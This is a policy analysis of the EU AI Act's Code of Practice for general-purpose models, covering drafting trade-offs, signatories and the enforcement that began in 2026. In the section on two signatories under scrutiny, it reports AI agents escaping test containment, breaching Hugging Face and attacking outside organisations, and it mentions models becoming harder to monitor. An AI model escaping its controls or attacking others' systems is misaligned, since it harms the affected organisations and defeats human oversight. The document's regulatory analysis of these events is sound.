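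An example with invented numbers shows what the chairs could have gained by softening the code for the most reluctant developer. Suppose strictness runs from 0, where a developer does nothing for safety, to 10. Developers A, B, C, D and E will sign a code no stricter than 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 respectively. The AI Act requires 3. Each developer does only what it is obliged to do, and signatories keep their promises.

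If the AI Office enforces the Act, every developer does at least 3, whether or not it signed, but otherwise developers that refused to sign do nothing.

| Code set at | Who signs | A to E, Act enforced | Lowest | A to E, Act not enforced | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C | 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 | 3 | 7, 7, 7, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

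With enforcement, no company falls below 3, wherever the chairs set the Code. Softening it from 7 to 4 lowers A, B and C by three points each and raises D by one. Softening it to 2 brings everyone down to the legal minimum, so the Code adds nothing to the law.

Without enforcement, a Code at 4 brings in D, which would otherwise do nothing. That helps, especially with harms that build up across many models. But if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the risk remains because E still does nothing. Only a Code at 2 raises the lowest level above zero, and it lowers A, B and C by five points each to raise E by two.

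Enforcement is usually uncertain. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI Office makes every developer comply with the Act. E's expected level is then 2.7 with the Code at 7 and 2.9 with the Code at 2. The softer Code therefore raises E's expected level by 0.2 points and lowers those of A, B and C by 4.1 points each. If the chance of enforcement is 50 per cent, the softer Code raises E's expected level by 1 point, from 1.5 to 2.5, and lowers the others by 4.5 points each. A concession to the laggard therefore protects against weak enforcement, but it lowers standards at the companies that would have accepted more.

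The law also rules out the only case in which this insurance would help. A Code at 2 would require less than the Act, so the authorities could not have judged it adequate. The softest lawful Code in the example is 3, which E would refuse, as would any developer that would accept only less than the law requires.

Softening the Code makes more sense for a developer like D, which will do what the Act requires and a little more. Meta's complaint that the Code went beyond the Act implies that Meta was in this group. If Kaplan meant it, a code closer to the text of Article 55 might have won Meta's signature, but it would have included little on outside testing, and the other signatories would have been freed from those duties too.

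### Where the illustration misleads

The drafters don't know the companies' real limits of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. They know only what companies tell them, and a company gains by sounding less willing than it is. Suppose C, whose real limit is 7, tells the chairs that it will go no higher than 5. If they believe C and set the Code at 5, then A, B and C each do two points less than they would at 7, and nobody new signs. Google signed despite the "red line" in February's joint paper, and drafters who take every such line literally will weaken the Code a lot without gaining signatures.

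How strict a Code a developer will accept also depends on the consequences of refusing, so the Commission could win a signature by making refusal less attractive, without weakening the Code. Its warning that non-signatories can expect more questions works in this way.

Strictness also varies from rule to rule, so one number can't describe it. A company may object to a single badly designed rule, such as the target for engineering hours, which the chairs can remove with little loss of safety. Splitting the Code let xAI accept strict safety rules while rejecting copyright rules that other developers signed. This raised coverage on safety without making the rules less strict, an option the illustration leaves out.

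The assumption that developers do only what they are bound to do is too harsh on some. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to publish more than the Code requires. If developer A would do 6 anyway, softening the Code from 7 to 4 lowers what it does by only one point. The assumption fits companies better when they are under pressure from rivals, and several of their safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if a competitor does.

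The example also has a single laggard, whereas xAI and Meta each fit part of that description. In July 2025 xAI had the least developed safety policy of the companies discussed here, but it signed the safety chapter. Meta had a published framework with a stopping rule, but it signed nothing. Softening the Code to win over the strongest objector may therefore do little to improve safety at the company with the weakest policy.

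The most important simplification is treating the Act's 3 as fixed. If the AI Office judged companies that don't sign by the Code, and held D and E to that level, a Code at 7 would produce 7 everywhere, and a concession to E would only lower the standard. Nemitz and Oueslati argued along these lines before publication, writing that the Commission could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter form, and that companies would then have to comply to access the European market.

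Their argument assumes that a company wants that access enough to accept the rules. Campos described a notice on Meta's download page telling users not to deploy a model in the EU, and expected the AI Office to reject it as a way of avoiding the Act. If a company runs a model on its own servers and leaves the market, Europeans lose the product and the company loses revenue there. But if anyone can download the model, a notice may cause neither loss, and the weights can reach Europe without the checks the Code requires.

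## How the rules have applied since August 2025

How much a softened Code reduces safety depends on whether the AI Office can hold companies to the AI Act without it. The Office had little means of doing so in the first year, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signatories were promised leniency during that year, but companies that had refused to sign could not be fined then either. The promise therefore gave signatories little advantage, unless the Commission later tries to fine companies for what they did in 2025.

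Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision in that year was "very cooperative".

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment did not delay the AI Office's powers. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The chairs had never put such imagery on the Code's fixed list of risks, arguing that other rules suited it better, and the ban strengthens that argument.

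| Date in 2026 | What happened | Companies concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Commission adopts procedural rules for investigating general-purpose models | All providers |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | All providers |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information | Some developers of the most advanced models; more than 30 firms on copyright |
| 11 September | Commission spokesperson mentions recalls of models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
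| 14 October | Euronews reports requests about two hacking incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Further questions about the incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open within weeks | OpenAI and Anthropic |

### The signatories a year later

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, down from 26 in August 2025. xAI was still the only company to have signed just one chapter.

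The shortening of the signatory list has had almost no effect on the safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are still on the list. Small firms such as Lawise and Accexible are gone. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them for another reason. The list also includes Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and the Canadian company Cohere. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are still missing.

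No company that refused to sign in 2025 had changed its mind a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. A month is a short time to judge by, but this suggests that the threat of enforcement alone was not enough to persuade Meta to sign.

### The Taskforce

Signatories can join the Signatory Taskforce, a benefit of signing that the Code does not mention. They set it up to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security and Copyright chapters (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

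Much of the final text depends on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "similarly safe", and companies can discuss what these words mean with their supervisor, the AI Office, in the Taskforce. A company that lost an argument over the drafts could try again there, perhaps by persuading the AI Office that a model that scores slightly higher on hacking tests is still similarly safe. The AI Office could also use the meetings to press less careful signatories to move closer to the practices of the best ones.

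Civil-society groups have no seat in the Taskforce, because its members are companies that signed the Code. They take part instead through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which in November elected a co-chair from CDT's European office, the organisation that led criticism of how the third draft handled discrimination. The forum discusses the Act in general, and its possible topics include AI companions and AI agents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Meta, which refused to sign, has no seat in the Taskforce either, and this will put it at a disadvantage if the AI Office measures non-signatories against the Code.

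### What the AI Office asked first

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but did not name any. She said not every provider received one, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

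The safety questions covered four subjects, and the chairs had rewritten the rules on each between the second draft and the final Code.

| What the Commission asked about | The matching rule in the final Code | Change from second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft of a model by people or by AI | Company sets a Security Goal above a minimum | Loosened |
| Access for outside evaluators | Outside tests before release, free access afterwards, with exemptions | Mostly tightened |
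| What the company does with safety recommendations from outside | Company describes how outside input informed its decision, but need not record disagreements | Loosened |
| Monitoring of models after release | Appropriate monitoring of every systemic risk identified | Tightened |

The question about outside recommendations matters most here. Companies had asked the chairs to drop the duty to record disagreements with evaluators, and may have persuaded them. The Commission can now ask what became of the evaluators' advice, and companies have a legal duty to answer. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying. Requests can recover some of the information lost when the duty was dropped, but only when an official thinks to ask, whereas a rule in the Code would have produced the record every time.

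On copyright, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mainly those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Only 21 companies were listed as signatories to the Copyright chapter two weeks later, so roughly ten or more of the recipients had probably not signed it, and the Commission could still pursue them.

The AI Office's capacity is a bigger worry. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If 15 companies each released two models a year and updated each Model Report once, the AI Office would receive 60 reports a year, more than one a week, on top of its own testing. It has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro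 Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission's draft rules from October would give it five years to fine an infringement. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years in total (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Two signatories under scrutiny

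OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies to face serious questions, had both signed the whole code. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

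In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

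On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The answer may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the EU market, and the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available there.

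This dispute makes the signatures more important than they were in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Safety and Security chapter, which covers development and internal use as well as sale. They could still argue, as the Commission itself does, that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, but they would be disputing a reading of the law that they had agreed to follow. Meta did not sign, so it could make the same argument without contradicting an earlier commitment.

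The incidents also test some of the chairs' other decisions:

- **Incident reports.** The final Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. How quickly it did so is not public.
- **Checks before internal use.** The chairs dropped the second draft's full assessment before a company's own staff use a model. That is the cut critics are most likely to blame, but it may not have mattered here. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and any assessment involves running the model. An earlier check might still have warned the testers how well the model could hack before they relied on a weak barrier.
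- **Security.** Both the second draft and the final Code concentrate on stopping someone from stealing the weights. The final text adds safeguards against a model copying itself out, but an agent that attacks another company's servers need not take its own weights along.

So it is hard to argue that the second draft would have prevented either incident. The problem seems to lie as much in what every version failed to foresee as in what changed between drafts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that agents break this assumption because they plan and act over long periods. They credit the Code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, which gets little attention in the Act itself, but warn that relying on industry to govern itself could weaken the constraints on agents.

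### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The Commission had said that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. But the only companies confirmed in these news reports to have received safety questions are OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them in August, and none replied immediately.

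The AI Office may have questioned the others too, since Virkkunen kept the recipients' names secret. The two signatories drew attention because they had disclosed serious incidents. A developer that hid an incident, or never noticed one, would have attracted no such questions. That is a perverse result for a system that relies on self-reporting, and it would affect signatories and non-signatories alike.

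xAI's position is the most unusual. Whether it has shown by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright, the two chapters it left out, is not public. The Commission's known action against Musk's companies over AI came under a different law. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X, after sexual images that people had made with xAI's Grok appeared there.

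That investigation concerns the platform and doesn't test whether xAI assessed the risk in the model itself, the gap CDT pointed to in 2025. But the Commission may interpret systemic risk more broadly than the Code's fixed list does. When enforcement began, it named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The Chinese developers' position has not changed since 2025. They are not on the list, and the AI Office has taken no public step that shows whether it considers their models subject to the safety rules. If it does, they must explain their safeguards without the Code, and the AI Office must assess them without the cooperation it gets from the Taskforce. Freely downloadable models would be the hardest case, because a company with no office or revenue in Europe has little reason to answer the AI Office.

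### What outsiders can compare

A fair test of the Code would compare what signatories, xAI and Meta did for their 2026 models, but outsiders can compare only what the companies chose to publish. At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed, had added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its framework in September 2025. Meta, which did not sign, later added loss of control to its own framework.

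On paper, Meta has moved closer to the Code's list of risks and has not visibly fallen further behind the signatories. But a framework states what a company intends to do, and doesn't show whether outsiders tested a model before release, how long they had, or what the company did when they found something.

Both signatories and non-signatories send the AI Office the documents that would answer those questions, but the public has no right to see them in full.

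Published documents could even mislead readers. Suppose a signatory brings in outside testers for all four fixed risks, sends the AI Office 200 pages and publishes a three-page summary, while a non-signatory tests its model only in-house and publishes a 60-page model card. Someone who read only the public documents would probably judge the non-signatory more careful. Because the duty to publish was weakened, nobody outside the AI Office can properly measure what the rest of the Code achieved.

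Some information may also emerge through two channels the AI Office has opened. One lets people who work with model providers securely report possible violations, and the other is for companies that build on the models. But the chairs dropped the third draft's requirement to tell staff about a reporting mailbox every year, so some employees may never learn that the first channel exists.

The Future Society, two other organisations and several individuals, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and evaluation results, and to use every enforcement measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Future Society protested against the third draft in 2025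 but now wants the Commission to enforce the final Code in full, which suggests that it considers the text worth defending despite the chairs' cuts.

### Changing the Code

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission, which means by August 2027 if counted from the Code's approval. The AI Office's recent briefings have covered AI incidents and the automation of AI research, so both are plausible subjects for the review. The chairs had removed the automation of AI research as a separate risk from the fixed list.

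Signatories would have to sign any new text again, so a review would reopen the bargaining of 2025. A company that dislikes a stricter rule could threaten to stay with the old version or leave, but its threat would be less convincing than before because the Commission can now investigate and fine companies that refuse.

The AI Office can also make the rules firmer without asking for new signatures, by explaining the existing rules. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, the part of the chapter on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The study interprets the text using the usual methods of EU law and the practice of other safety-critical industries. It turns the duty to allocate four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) into a detailed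 checklist. It covers the measure on risk culture, where the chairs had left the protection of whistleblowers, in less detail.

The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). If the AI Office has already described a suitable evaluator, a company will find it harder to claim that it could not find one.
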